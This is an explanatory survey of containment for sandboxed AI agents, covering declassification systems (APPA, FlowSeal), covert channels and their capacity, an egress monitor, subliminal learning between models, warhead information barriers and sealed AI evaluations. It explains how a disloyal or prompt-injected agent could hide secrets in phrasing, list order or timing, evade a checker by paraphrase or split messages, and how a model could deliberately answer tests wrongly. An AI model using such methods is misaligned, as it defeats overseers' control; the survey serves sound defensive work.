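Kravchenko and colleagues' system, APPA, lets the agent do its restricted reading in a temporary copy of itself. Before the copy opens the data, the agent fixes the form of the answer, which can include yes-or-no values, numbers within a range and choices from a closed list, but no free text. After the copy answers, the system discards everything else the copy read or wrote. In one example, the copy reads a public web page about a software fault and returns only a ticket number, a severity and a component name.

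An answer in a fixed form can still be unsafe to release. A manipulated copy can choose a false value from the list, and a number within a range can carry a secret. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore leave the operator to decide whether the answer may have a looser label than the data it came from. With APPA, the operator can make that decision in advance about a short list of values, which is much easier than judging paragraphs as they arrive.

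For anything else, an authorised person or program can approve one exact action, and the approval expires after that action. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) ties each approval to the recipient, the content and the specific versions of the source data, so an agent can't get a harmless draft approved and then send something else. Messages between an agent and its helpers keep their labels, so a helper can't declassify information without authorisation. Such narrow approvals also help when a message waits in a queue until the conditions under which it was approved no longer hold, a problem described in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026).

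APPA can also make an action depend on what the agent has already done. An operator would program the one-time pad rule this way. The log covers only actions reported to the system, so, like any exit log, it doesn't include what other people have published.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three 2026 models on 20 multi-step corporate tasks of their own. It completed 87 to 91 per cent of them, depending on the model and instructions, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Two versions of FIDES completed 36 to 46 per cent, and attacks succeeded in 26 to 35 per cent of runs. Most of that gap is probably due to the rules rather than the systems, because the team wrote the FIDES rules themselves and left out several requirements that the tasks tested, such as sending a document to exactly the right recipient. Removing features from APPA was a more informative test. One model completed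 only 56.5 per cent of the tasks without the temporary copies, and only 35 per cent without APPA's suggestions for getting past a block. No attacks succeeded in either case, so these features helped the agent complete more tasks without weakening its security.

### A language model as the declassifier

Fixed forms can't carry an explanation, so an operator who wants readable reports needs something that can judge free text. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model for this in a system called FlowSeal, which protects people's private records from outsiders who try to persuade an AI assistant to reveal them.

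Whenever the assistant tries to send or share something with a recipient the owner has neither approved nor banned, an ordinary program stops the message and calls the checker, a separate language model that receives only the relevant protected records and the proposed text. The checker outputs "safe" if nothing in the text derives from a record, and "blocked" otherwise. Its output includes no reasons, since these could reveal what the records contain. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unapproved recipient as long as the checker makes no mistakes.

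They report what happened when they changed parts of the system, but not how often the checker errs by itself. They tested these changes with an attack in which an outsider sets up a shared document and invites the assistant to fill in its section, so that revealing a diagnosis looks like ordinary teamwork. They ran 105 scenarios three times each, and another language model scored the leaks.

| Version of FlowSeal | Private items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
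|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Assistant not told the rules | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Checker replaced by constant approval | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Checker replaced by constant refusal | 1.3% | 0% |

The checker clearly matters, since leaks rose from 0.5 to 24.9 per cent when it approved everything. But the complete system's low figure also depends on an assistant that knows the rules and tries to follow them. When the assistant didn't know them, 8.8 per cent of the items leaked even with the checker running. For an agent that an operator doesn't trust, 8.8 per cent is a better starting estimate than 0.5. Even that may be too low, because the assistant in these tests was only confused, while a disloyal agent could search for wording that the checker misses or include instructions to the checker in its report.

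Shim and colleagues say the checker's main weakness is paraphrase. It sometimes misses facts that are reworded or placed inside a longer sentence. They also tested FlowSeal on real Gmail and Notion accounts, where it cut leaks from 34.7 per cent under an earlier defence to zero. That test counted only word-for-word copies, so it could not have detected paraphrased leaks, the failure they consider most common.

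The system also blocks too much, sometimes stopping a harmless message that only mentions a record by name. When the owner of the data was willing to consent, FlowSeal delivered only 33 per cent of the information that it should have, while four other defences delivered 61 to 86 per cent. Shim and colleagues attribute this mostly to the assistant asking for consent less often.

FlowSeal checks whether a text derives from a protected record. That makes sense for a diagnosis that the outsider has no right to know, but even a more accurate checker couldn't pick out hazardous content this way, because every honest report on sandboxed work derives from the protected log. "A full disk crashed one run" and "the ceramic coating made the difference" come from the same file and have the same label, so a rule based on labels has to treat them alike. Telling them apart requires knowledge of the device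 and of what readers could do with each sentence, which the file's label doesn't provide.

Labels can also miss a hazard. If the agent works out a dangerous method entirely from published papers, every source has a public label, and so does the result. An operator can label everything the agent writes as restricted, but somebody still has to judge each sentence before it leaves the sandbox.

Whoever makes that judgement also has to remember the earlier ones. Shim and colleagues warn that an attacker could split one protected fact across several messages, each of which looks harmless to the checker. Their checker compares each new message with the protected records but has no access to the messages already sent. To apply the compilation rule, it would need those messages and any other information the reader is likely to have.

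## Covert channels in permitted outputs

Even a checker that remembers every earlier message judges a new one by its meaning. An agent can therefore pass a secret to an accomplice among the readers through a report in which every sentence is true and harmless. It encodes the secret in choices that nobody would question, such as the order of the items or when it sends the report.

### The confinement problem

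Lampson's coded bill is an example of the confinement problem, which is how to stop somebody else's program (the service) from passing a customer's data to the program's owner. The customer can detect bad work from the faulty results, but a leak usually leaves no sign.

Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels are outputs the service must produce, such as its bill. Covert channels are effects nobody intended for communication, such as how much the service slows down other programs on the same computer. For a sandboxed agent, the equivalents might be a folder shared with another project, the report to the overseer and the run's duration. An operator can remove the shared folder but not the report. Later writers often use "covert channel" for signals hidden in legitimate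 outputs too.

What counts as a covert channel depends on the system's rules. As Gligor (1993) notes in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, one policy may authorise a flow of information that another forbids. Looking for covert channels is also pointless if a program can already release the data openly. For example, an operator who lets an agent email anyone has no reason to check whether its choice of synonyms encodes hidden data.

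Lampson's remedy was masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the service can only accept or refuse the job. A sandbox operator could do the same with much of a report by having a trusted program fill in the counts, dates and measurements from the test equipment. Only the agent can supply its reasons for choosing a test, so those can't be masked. Masking the load on the computer may mean slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. Lampson conceded that this could take a lot of resources and suggested limiting the channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative for customers who can accept some leakage.

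### How much a choice of words can carry

A channel's capacity is the most information it can carry, measured in bits per use or bits per second. If the agent can choose freely among four equally acceptable phrasings, its choice carries log₂(4) = 2 bits. Fifty such choices allow 2¹⁰⁰ different reports and so carry 100 bits, which matches the counting bound. Five choices carry 10 bits, enough to identify the winner among 1,024 designs.

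If something garbles the signal on the way, the formula for capacity per use is

C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)].

Here X is the phrasing the agent picked, Y is the phrasing the reader sees, and H(X|Y) is the reader's remaining uncertainty about X after seeing Y. The maximum is over how often the agent uses each phrasing.

Suppose an editor replaces a random half of the agent's phrasings with random picks from the same four options. Each choice can then carry 0.45 bits, so a report with fifty choices can carry nearly 23. To reduce that to about 1 bit per report, the editor has to replace nine in ten phrasings, and a year of weekly reports could still carry about 50 bits. These figures are upper limits, and an honest agent would not use the channel at all.

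### Thresholds in bits per second

In 1985 the US Department of Defense adopted the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria as its standard for judging computer security. A chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels* grades channels by speed.

| Speed of the channel | Advice in the guideline | Time to leak 10 bits at this speed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | Anything faster is "high" and has no place in a secure system | 0.1 seconds |
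| 1 bit per second | Anything slower is acceptable in most settings | 10 seconds |
| 1 bit per 10 seconds | Where possible, the system should be able to log the use of anything faster | 100 seconds |

The top threshold was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. The guideline allows slow channels because slowing them further usually slows the system for honest users too.

The guideline's thresholds make sense if the secrets are large files, since a megabyte takes about three months to leak at 1 bit per second. But they offer almost no protection for the identity of the winning design. A daily report with fifty free choices averages about 0.001 bits per second, less than one-eightieth of the rate at which the guideline recommends logging, yet each report could carry the winner's catalogue number ten times over.

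### Short secrets

Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argued in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone can't show whether a short secret is safe. They described a channel that takes 1 unit of time to send its first bit, 2 for the second, 4 for the third, and so on. Its capacity, a long-run average rate, is zero because each bit takes twice as long as the one before. The channel still sends four bits without error in 15 units of time. Ten bits would take 1,023 units, or about 17 minutes if a unit is one second.

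Moskowitz and Kang proposed using a "small message criterion" alongside channel capacity. It specifies how long a message the operator can tolerate leaking, in how much time and with what accuracy. They left the numbers to the system's designer, and asked whether it matters if a 10-bit message takes a second or a week to leak. It matters for a password that changes every day, because the password will have expired before a week-long leak finishes. A winning design will be just as useful next year, so the time limit for leaking one has to cover the whole life of the project.

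Limiting the accuracy of a covert channel gives less protection than one might expect. Suppose each of the ten bits arrives correctly nine times out of ten. The reader gets the whole number right 35 per cent of the time. A reader who can also test the ten designs whose numbers differ from the message by one bit will find the winning design 74 per cent of the time. A suitable criterion for this secret would therefore allow no more than a bit or two, at any accuracy, over all the reports the project ever produces.

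### What each defence closes

No single defence covers every choice that the agent makes, so operators have to combine several.

| Defence | What it closes | What remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Choice of wording and layout | The value in each field | No room for explanation |
| Standard order | Signals in the order of items | Which items the agent includes | Loss of any meaningful order |
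| Rewriting by an independent party | Wording and sentence structure | Which facts the agent mentions | Errors and delay |
| Fixed release times and sizes | Timing and length | Everything in the content | Late warnings, and padding or cuts |
| Added noise | Part of the capacity of whatever it affects | A weaker signal | Less accurate or slower reports |
| Limit on the number of reports | The build-up over time | The full capacity of each report | Less oversight |

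An agent can hide information in the order of a list. The eight designs that passed the early screen can appear in 40,320 different orders, enough to encode 15 bits, so a harmless-looking list could identify the winner. Sorting the list by something the agent can't change, such as catalogue number, removes this channel, but the overseer loses any ranking that the agent's order expressed.

A fixed format still lets the agent choose the values. Ten tick boxes can hold 10 bits, but an agent using them as a code generally has to tick some falsely. An auditor can check a tick against the equipment's records, but can't check a choice between two equally good words that way.

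With fixed release times, a problem discovered just after the morning report waits until the next day. An emergency alarm would solve this, but an agent that can set it off once, on any day of the year, can signal about 8.5 bits by choosing the day. Equipment that the agent doesn't control should therefore trigger the alarm.

Noise can also slow honest users down. In an example from Moskowitz and Kang, a change to a shared database goes through only if every user's program agrees, so a disloyal program can signal by refusing. The system can disguise this with random refusals. With fifteen users who each refuse 10 per cent of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15, and an honest user needs about five attempts to make a change. At 30 per cent, the capacity falls to 0.005 bits, but the honest user needs about 210 attempts.

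A buffer called the pump limits leaks through the timing of acknowledgements. It accepts messages on their way into the protected system and confirms each one after a random delay based on the recipient's recent average response time. Honest users lose little speed if both sides normally respond at about the same rate. An operator could use a pump for the overseer's questions to a sandbox, but it wouldn't prevent leaks through the content of the answers.

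### A monitor for agents' messages

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) presents a program that combines most of these defences to check everything an AI agent sends. The design assumes that an attacker has already subverted the agent, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. The attacker can't alter the monitor, but knows the defences, controls what the agent sends and when, and has an accomplice who can see the messages. Language models can hide information in ordinary-looking text, sometimes so well that no test can detect it, so Metere concentrates on destroying hidden signals rather than finding them.

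For text, the monitor first removes features that have no legitimate use and puts structured data in a standard order. It then estimates how much hidden information the message could carry. Later stages standardise or rewrite the wording and set when the message is sent. The monitor also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each recipient. The budget refills at a steady rate, and when it runs out, the monitor delays or blocks suspicious messages.

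Metere built fifteen methods of hiding data in text, images, sound and timing, each with a matching decoder, and measured how much information the decoders recovered. With every defence switched on, fourteen of the channels carried nothing. The fifteenth used a property of images that can't be standardised without ruining the pictures, and the monitor limited it to 3 bits per image. Rounding the times of messages left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while releasing them at a constant rate closed it.

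The default settings are weaker because Metere didn't want the monitor to damage legitimate messages from the first day. In the text tests, these settings removed only about 60 per cent of the capacity. Four channels kept all their capacity, although the monitor flagged every attempt.

A result of zero applies only to the methods tested, and an attacker who knows the defences can invent others. Having a language model rephrase the whole message is the broadest defence against unforeseen signals in wording, but Metere left this defence out of the benchmark because its output varies and it needs a live model. If that model is unavailable, the monitor lets the message through without rephrasing it. When the sandbox has hazardous content, the monitor should hold the message back instead.

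The refilling budget has the weakness that Moskowitz and Kang identified. Even at 1 bit a day, an agent can leak the winner's number in ten days, so a budget for a short secret should never refill. Metere also acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

### Signals that a filter for meaning misses

The clearest evidence that harmless-looking data can carry a signal comes from experiments that trained language models on such data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from unrelated data. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and used the rest to train a "student", which started as a copy of the same model. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports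 that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies passed through numbers in the same way.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three smaller models. The effect was strong in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. A simple classifier could hardly tell the numbers of a teacher with a preference from those of an ordinary one. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

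The researchers expected a narrower format to weaken the effect, but with Qwen, single digits generally passed on animal preferences more strongly than three-digit numbers did. This doesn't contradict the capacity calculation, because each student trained on 10,000 lists of up to ten numbers. Even with single digits, those lists have room for about 330,000 bits, far more than it takes to name an animal. Restricting the format of each message therefore protects very little when there are thousands of messages.

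Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences instead of numbers. Their teacher paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and another model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals tested, dolphins and eagles. The experiment shows that a rewriter can add a signal of its own, so an operator shouldn't use a copy of the agent to rewrite the agent's outputs. Because the teacher with the preference also did the rewriting, the experiment doesn't show whether an independent rewriter would remove a signal.

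Transfer works best when teacher and student share a starting model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the teacher's instruction acts much like adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. Learning to imitate the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar pattern. A different model represents the same ideas with different patterns, so training on the numbers gives it little of the teacher's preference for owls. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still detected transfer between model families, though it was noisier. It also found that more data makes the signal more specific. With 1,000 examples, the intended animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 animals, but with 40,000 examples this was true for 14.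 An operator who tests only a small sample of the outputs could therefore miss what a model would learn from all of them.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in open models only when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common way to save money, rather than the whole model. It also depended on the opening instructions. One student model named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in 13 per cent without them. Cloud and colleagues got their main results through OpenAI's training service, whose methods aren't public, so these limits may not apply there.

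*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can pass on something closer to knowledge of which design works than a preference for owls. The team trained teachers on school science questions and students only on numbers the teachers generated. One small Qwen student's score on new questions rose from 50 to 56 per cent, but fell to 47 when it trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. The two Gemma students hardly changed. The team also trained teachers to refuse requests containing certain trigger words. Students trained on those teachers' text almost never learned to do this, but some did when trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that broad traits affect a teacher's output in many places and narrow ones in few. If so, a single fact, such as which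 design won, would probably be hard to pass on through text, though they didn't test one.

The risk arises when somebody trains another model on a sandbox's outputs, rather than when a person reads them. The trained model may absorb the agent's secrets, particularly if it shares the agent's starting model. Reading the data is a poor safeguard against this, and it makes more sense to examine the trained model. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method that can identify such a transfer and prevent it without making the trained model worse at its task.

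Replacing text with scores may not close a covert channel either. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with a hidden preference only graded a student model's work, and the student learned from the grades. The preference demonstrably passed to the student in 17 of 46 valid experiments, including some in which the student wrote only numbers.

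## Yes-or-no answers from a sealed computation

An operator who worries about signals hidden in reports can instead have a program inside the sandbox compute one answer from a short list fixed in advance, such as "pass" or "fail", and release only that. Arms-control researchers have worked on this arrangement since the 1990s because nuclear inspectors face an extreme version of the overseer's problem. They have to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning how to build one.

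The United States and Russia have mostly avoided the difficulty in their treaties by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026. A treaty on stored warheads, or on dismantling them, would require inspectors to check the warheads themselves, which no two states have yet tried under an arms-control agreement.

### A light in place of a measurement

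An information barrier is an automated system that measures a secret object, such as a nuclear warhead, and displays only a verdict, typically as a green or red light. Its detectors collect data that could reveal the warhead's design, so the inspectors and the warhead's owner both have to trust the machinery between the detectors and the light.

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains that the host and the inspector need to trust the system for opposite reasons. The host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the system reveals nothing about the design. The inspector must be sure that the light reflects a real measurement. The host usually keeps the equipment before an inspection and so has a chance to rig it. If the inspector kept it instead, the host would have to worry about a hidden recorder.

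Examining the electronics can't assure either side that nobody added an extra function during manufacture. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that a modern chip can contain millions of components far too small for X-ray imaging to show.

The parties also have to decide what the green light means. In an attribute check, it means the object has certain agreed properties, such as more than a minimum mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency took this approach in a joint project from 1996 to 2002. An attribute check needs no secret reference object, but a host who knows the minimum also knows how much plutonium it could remove and still pass. In template matching, green means the object matches a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as genuine,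 perhaps because the inspector picked it from a deployed missile. This is harder to fool, but somebody has to guard the reference warhead from then on.

### Detectors that start partly filled

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces somebody that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Their best-known version appeared in *Nature* in 2014. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and into an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with the count that will bring its total to an agreed figure if the object is genuine.

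Suppose the agreed total is 100 and there are three detectors.

| Detector | Host's preload | Genuine item adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 100 | 60 | 130 |
| 2 | 30 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The inspector sees only the totals. For a genuine item, every total is 100. The inspector could have predicted this, so the totals reveal nothing about the design.

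Neutron counts vary by chance, and a total that averages 100 typically varies by about 10. The preloads have to vary in the same way. If the host always loaded exactly 70 into the first detector, only the 30 added by the object would vary, by five or six. After many tests, the inspector could infer the 30 from this smaller variation.

A host could still cheat by preloading 40, 30 and 50 to suit the fake. The inspector therefore decides at the last minute which set of detectors goes with the reference warhead and which with the inspected item. If the two objects are identical, the choice makes no difference. If the host has tailored one set to a fake, that set has a 50 per cent chance of ending up with the reference, in which case both measurements fail. Each further round halves the host's chance of escaping detection, to about 3 per cent after five rounds.

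Researchers later tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, using blocks of aluminium and steel in place of warheads and an agreed total of about 1,200. The arrangement that matched the reference produced level totals, and three altered arrangements clearly failed. A fourth altered arrangement, with one steel block swapped for aluminium, gave a result that chance alone would produce about once in 80 tests, so the inspector would have needed to repeat that test to be confident.

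A panel at Sandia National Laboratories had already found more basic problems. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, note that the procedure proves only that the objects are alike. Without an authenticated reference, they could all be empty containers.

Their other main concern was that the secret is safe only if every test succeeds. In the table, a total of 130 shows that the fake lets through 30 more neutrons than a real warhead. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would see 70, 30 and 50, and could subtract each from 100 to get the protected picture. Slight misalignments leave traces that are too faint to notice in one test but could add up over many tests. Inspectors would also want to watch the equipment reject a known fake, and that rejection would expose part of the preload.

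The panel suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone counts them, so that the inspector can't tell which part of the picture a wrong total came from. It didn't know whether the spread of the totals might still reveal something.

The 2012 design handles a failed beam better. It uses two matching detector arrays, one for the reference and one for the inspected item, which start with the same random numbers. Each detector can show only the values 0 to 7. If a detector starts at 5 and the object adds 4, the count passes 7, restarts at 0 and ends at 1. Every reading is equally likely whatever the object is, so one array alone reveals nothing, and comparing the two shows only how the objects differ. Glaser and colleagues tested this only in simulations of a hypothetical detector.

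### Circuits that both sides can take apart

Kowitt and colleagues redesigned the information barrier to be simple enough to inspect. Their circuit uses no software and has about 500 ordinary electronic parts, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them carry the detector's raw signal.

Uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, strongly absorbs neutrons of particular speeds. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the circuit can select neutrons by arrival time. It counts only those in two agreed time windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one where it doesn't, and discards everything else before anyone can record it. The inspector divides the first count rate by the second and compares the ratio with the one for the reference object. The ratio gives more information than a light does, so the host also places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam to keep the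 inspector from working out the object's composition.

The ratio was 0.372 for the genuine item, plates of highly enriched uranium, and 0.482 for the fake, which used depleted uranium. This gap of about six standard deviations is strong evidence that the circuit can detect the wrong material. However, the result comes from the two days when the neutron source was stable, and the team hasn't yet tested a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

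The parties still have to trust the equipment. Under one proposed procedure, the inspector supplies several copies of it and the host takes apart all but two. With ten copies, two sabotaged ones would both escape inspection only once in 45 times. A single sabotaged copy would escape one time in five, so the procedure is a poor safeguard if one leak is enough to do harm.

### Sealed tests of AI models

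AI developers and outside evaluators are in a similar position. An evaluator wants to keep test questions secret, either because they are hazardous or because a developer could train a model on them. The developer doesn't want to hand over the model's weights. If they run the test in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, neither has to reveal the questions or the weights to the other.

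The enclave also produces a signed hash of the software it is running. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different string. Each side compares the signed hash with the hash of the program it reviewed, and sends its secrets only if they match. This is template matching for software, and it works much better than for warheads because genuine copies of a file are identical.

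In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they ran GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. Only the researcher who started the test received the results. The process took 28 minutes. Moving the files and running the test took just over one minute, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

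The first test with real secrets followed in 2026. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nonprofit AVERI put unpublished questions on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. Google could see neither the questions nor the replies, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

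The evaluator in the pilot, AVERI, received much more than a yes or no. Its staff decrypted the model's replies and graded them by hand, and the report on the pilot contains no scores. The pilot shows that an enclave can keep each side's secrets from the other during a test, but not how little information an overseer could manage with, because AVERI read everything the model wrote.

Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, presents the privacy of both sides as cryptographically verifiable, but the technical report is more cautious. AVERI accepted the arrangement even though it couldn't inspect all of Google's code, some of which was proprietary. Outsiders couldn't rebuild every part of the operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services verified the signed report. Normally an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the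 chip maker collude. In this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model, so AVERI was in much the same position as an inspector using the host's equipment.

Even a perfectly verified enclave controls which program runs but not what its outputs reveal. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) therefore train the language model inside the enclave to avoid repeating secrets and add a monitor that rewrites any output containing them. In one of their examples, Alice has a patient's notes and Bob asks whether the symptoms are consistent with stable angina, a heart condition. A "yes" would pass their test, which looks for sensitive inputs in the output, but would still tell Bob the likely diagnosis.

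### A language model as the go-between

Many questions an overseer would ask, such as whether an agent kept to its task, can't be answered with a neutron count or a simple formula. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the private material to a language model that both sides trust. The parties agree in advance on the model, its exact instructions, and what may go in and come out. The model keeps no memory afterwards.

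In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data dangerously, and the company doesn't want to show its code. The model reads the code and may answer only YES or NO. The company's secrets are fairly safe even if the model is unreliable, because one answer carries at most one bit of information. The restriction doesn't help the regulator, who can't tell a mistaken NO from a correct one.

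Shumailov and colleagues accept that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, which rest on mathematical proofs. To test a model as a judge, they gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand small networks and asked whether a proposed colouring of each gave every pair of connected points different colours. It was right 35 per cent of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually correct, but it recognised only 14 per cent of the valid ones. The model dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to how current models perform. Gemini was also better at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking it directly, which suggests using ordinary code wherever a question is precise enough.

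Better models may not stop a dishonest company from cheating. For both sides to verify the model inside an enclave, its weights generally have to be public. The company can then run its own copy and keep adjusting its code until the answer is NO, without fixing the fault. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that public models make such attacks easier to prepare. Keeping the model secret would make them harder, but then the regulator would have to trust whoever chose it.

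### Published questions with hidden answers

Hashes also offer a way to test models for hazardous knowledge without an enclave. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions in plain language and the correct answers only as hashes. A developer puts the questions to a model, hashes its replies and checks which ones match. Nobody can run a hash backwards to recover an answer. Even the auditor who compiles the test never sees the answers, because the experts who write the questions hash their own answers, then answer each other's questions and hash those answers too. The auditor keeps the questions on which enough hashes agree.

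An attacker can still find a yes-or-no answer by hashing both words and seeing which one matches. Bricman recommends a deliberately slow hashing method that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. At that speed, someone with the catalogue of 1,024 designs could identify the winner from its hashed number in about 17 hours at most. A million possible answers would take nearly two years on one core, or a week on a hundred. A language model can shorten the search by ranking the most likely answers first. Bricman suggests that a model able to do this already has some of the knowledge. That is reasonable, but the hash still lets the attacker confirm which guess is correct.

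Releasing only the total score would not prevent this. An attacker could still use the differencing attack by changing one answer and seeing whether the score falls.

The questions can be dangerous too, even when the answers are hidden. For example, "Which ceramic coating gets the device through its final test?" reveals most of what a competitor needs. Bricman treats this as an attention hazard and cites a report that al-Qaeda turned to biological weapons after its enemies kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. One remedy is to mix the dangerous questions with harmless ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If a tenth of the questions are hazardous, a model could score 90 per cent without answering any of the hazardous ones correctly.

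An enclave keeps the questions private. It can also provide a signed record of the result, whereas a developer who runs a hashmark alone can lie about the score. Neither method can detect a model that knows the answers and deliberately gets them wrong.

### Checking the verdict

Limiting a program to a short list of answers protects the sandbox's operator even if the program is faulty. The overseer needs another reason to trust the answer, and reading the program's code may not be enough if a language model makes the judgement.

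The Sandia panel suggested letting inspectors supply an object that should fail. In a sandbox, the overseer could submit an invented log with a known fault, like those for testing a summarising model, and a "fail" for it would reveal nothing about the real logs. The operator would have to run the same verified program on every log without being able to tell which were invented. Even then, the overseer would learn only whether the program catches the kinds of fault included in the invented logs.

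The same limit applies to the questions. When the overseer asks whether the agent tested all 1,024 designs, the answer can be a truthful "yes" even if the agent also spent a week designing a second device. Someone reading the full log or a summary might have noticed the second device. The operator could add a third answer, "something else needs attention", but a program would then have to judge what counts. As in the chat studies, nobody outside could check that judgement against the records.

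An overseer can learn more by repeating a question, particularly if they can change it each time. If an inspector could set a new minimum mass for each attribute check, they could narrow down a warhead's plutonium content by halving the possible range with each check, just as ten questions can pick out one design. The parties can prevent this by writing a single minimum into the treaty.

Fixing the question isn't always enough, because the true answer may change as the work goes on. If the overseer asks every Friday whether any design has passed, the date of the first "yes" gives the same clue as the timing of the one-word report "done".
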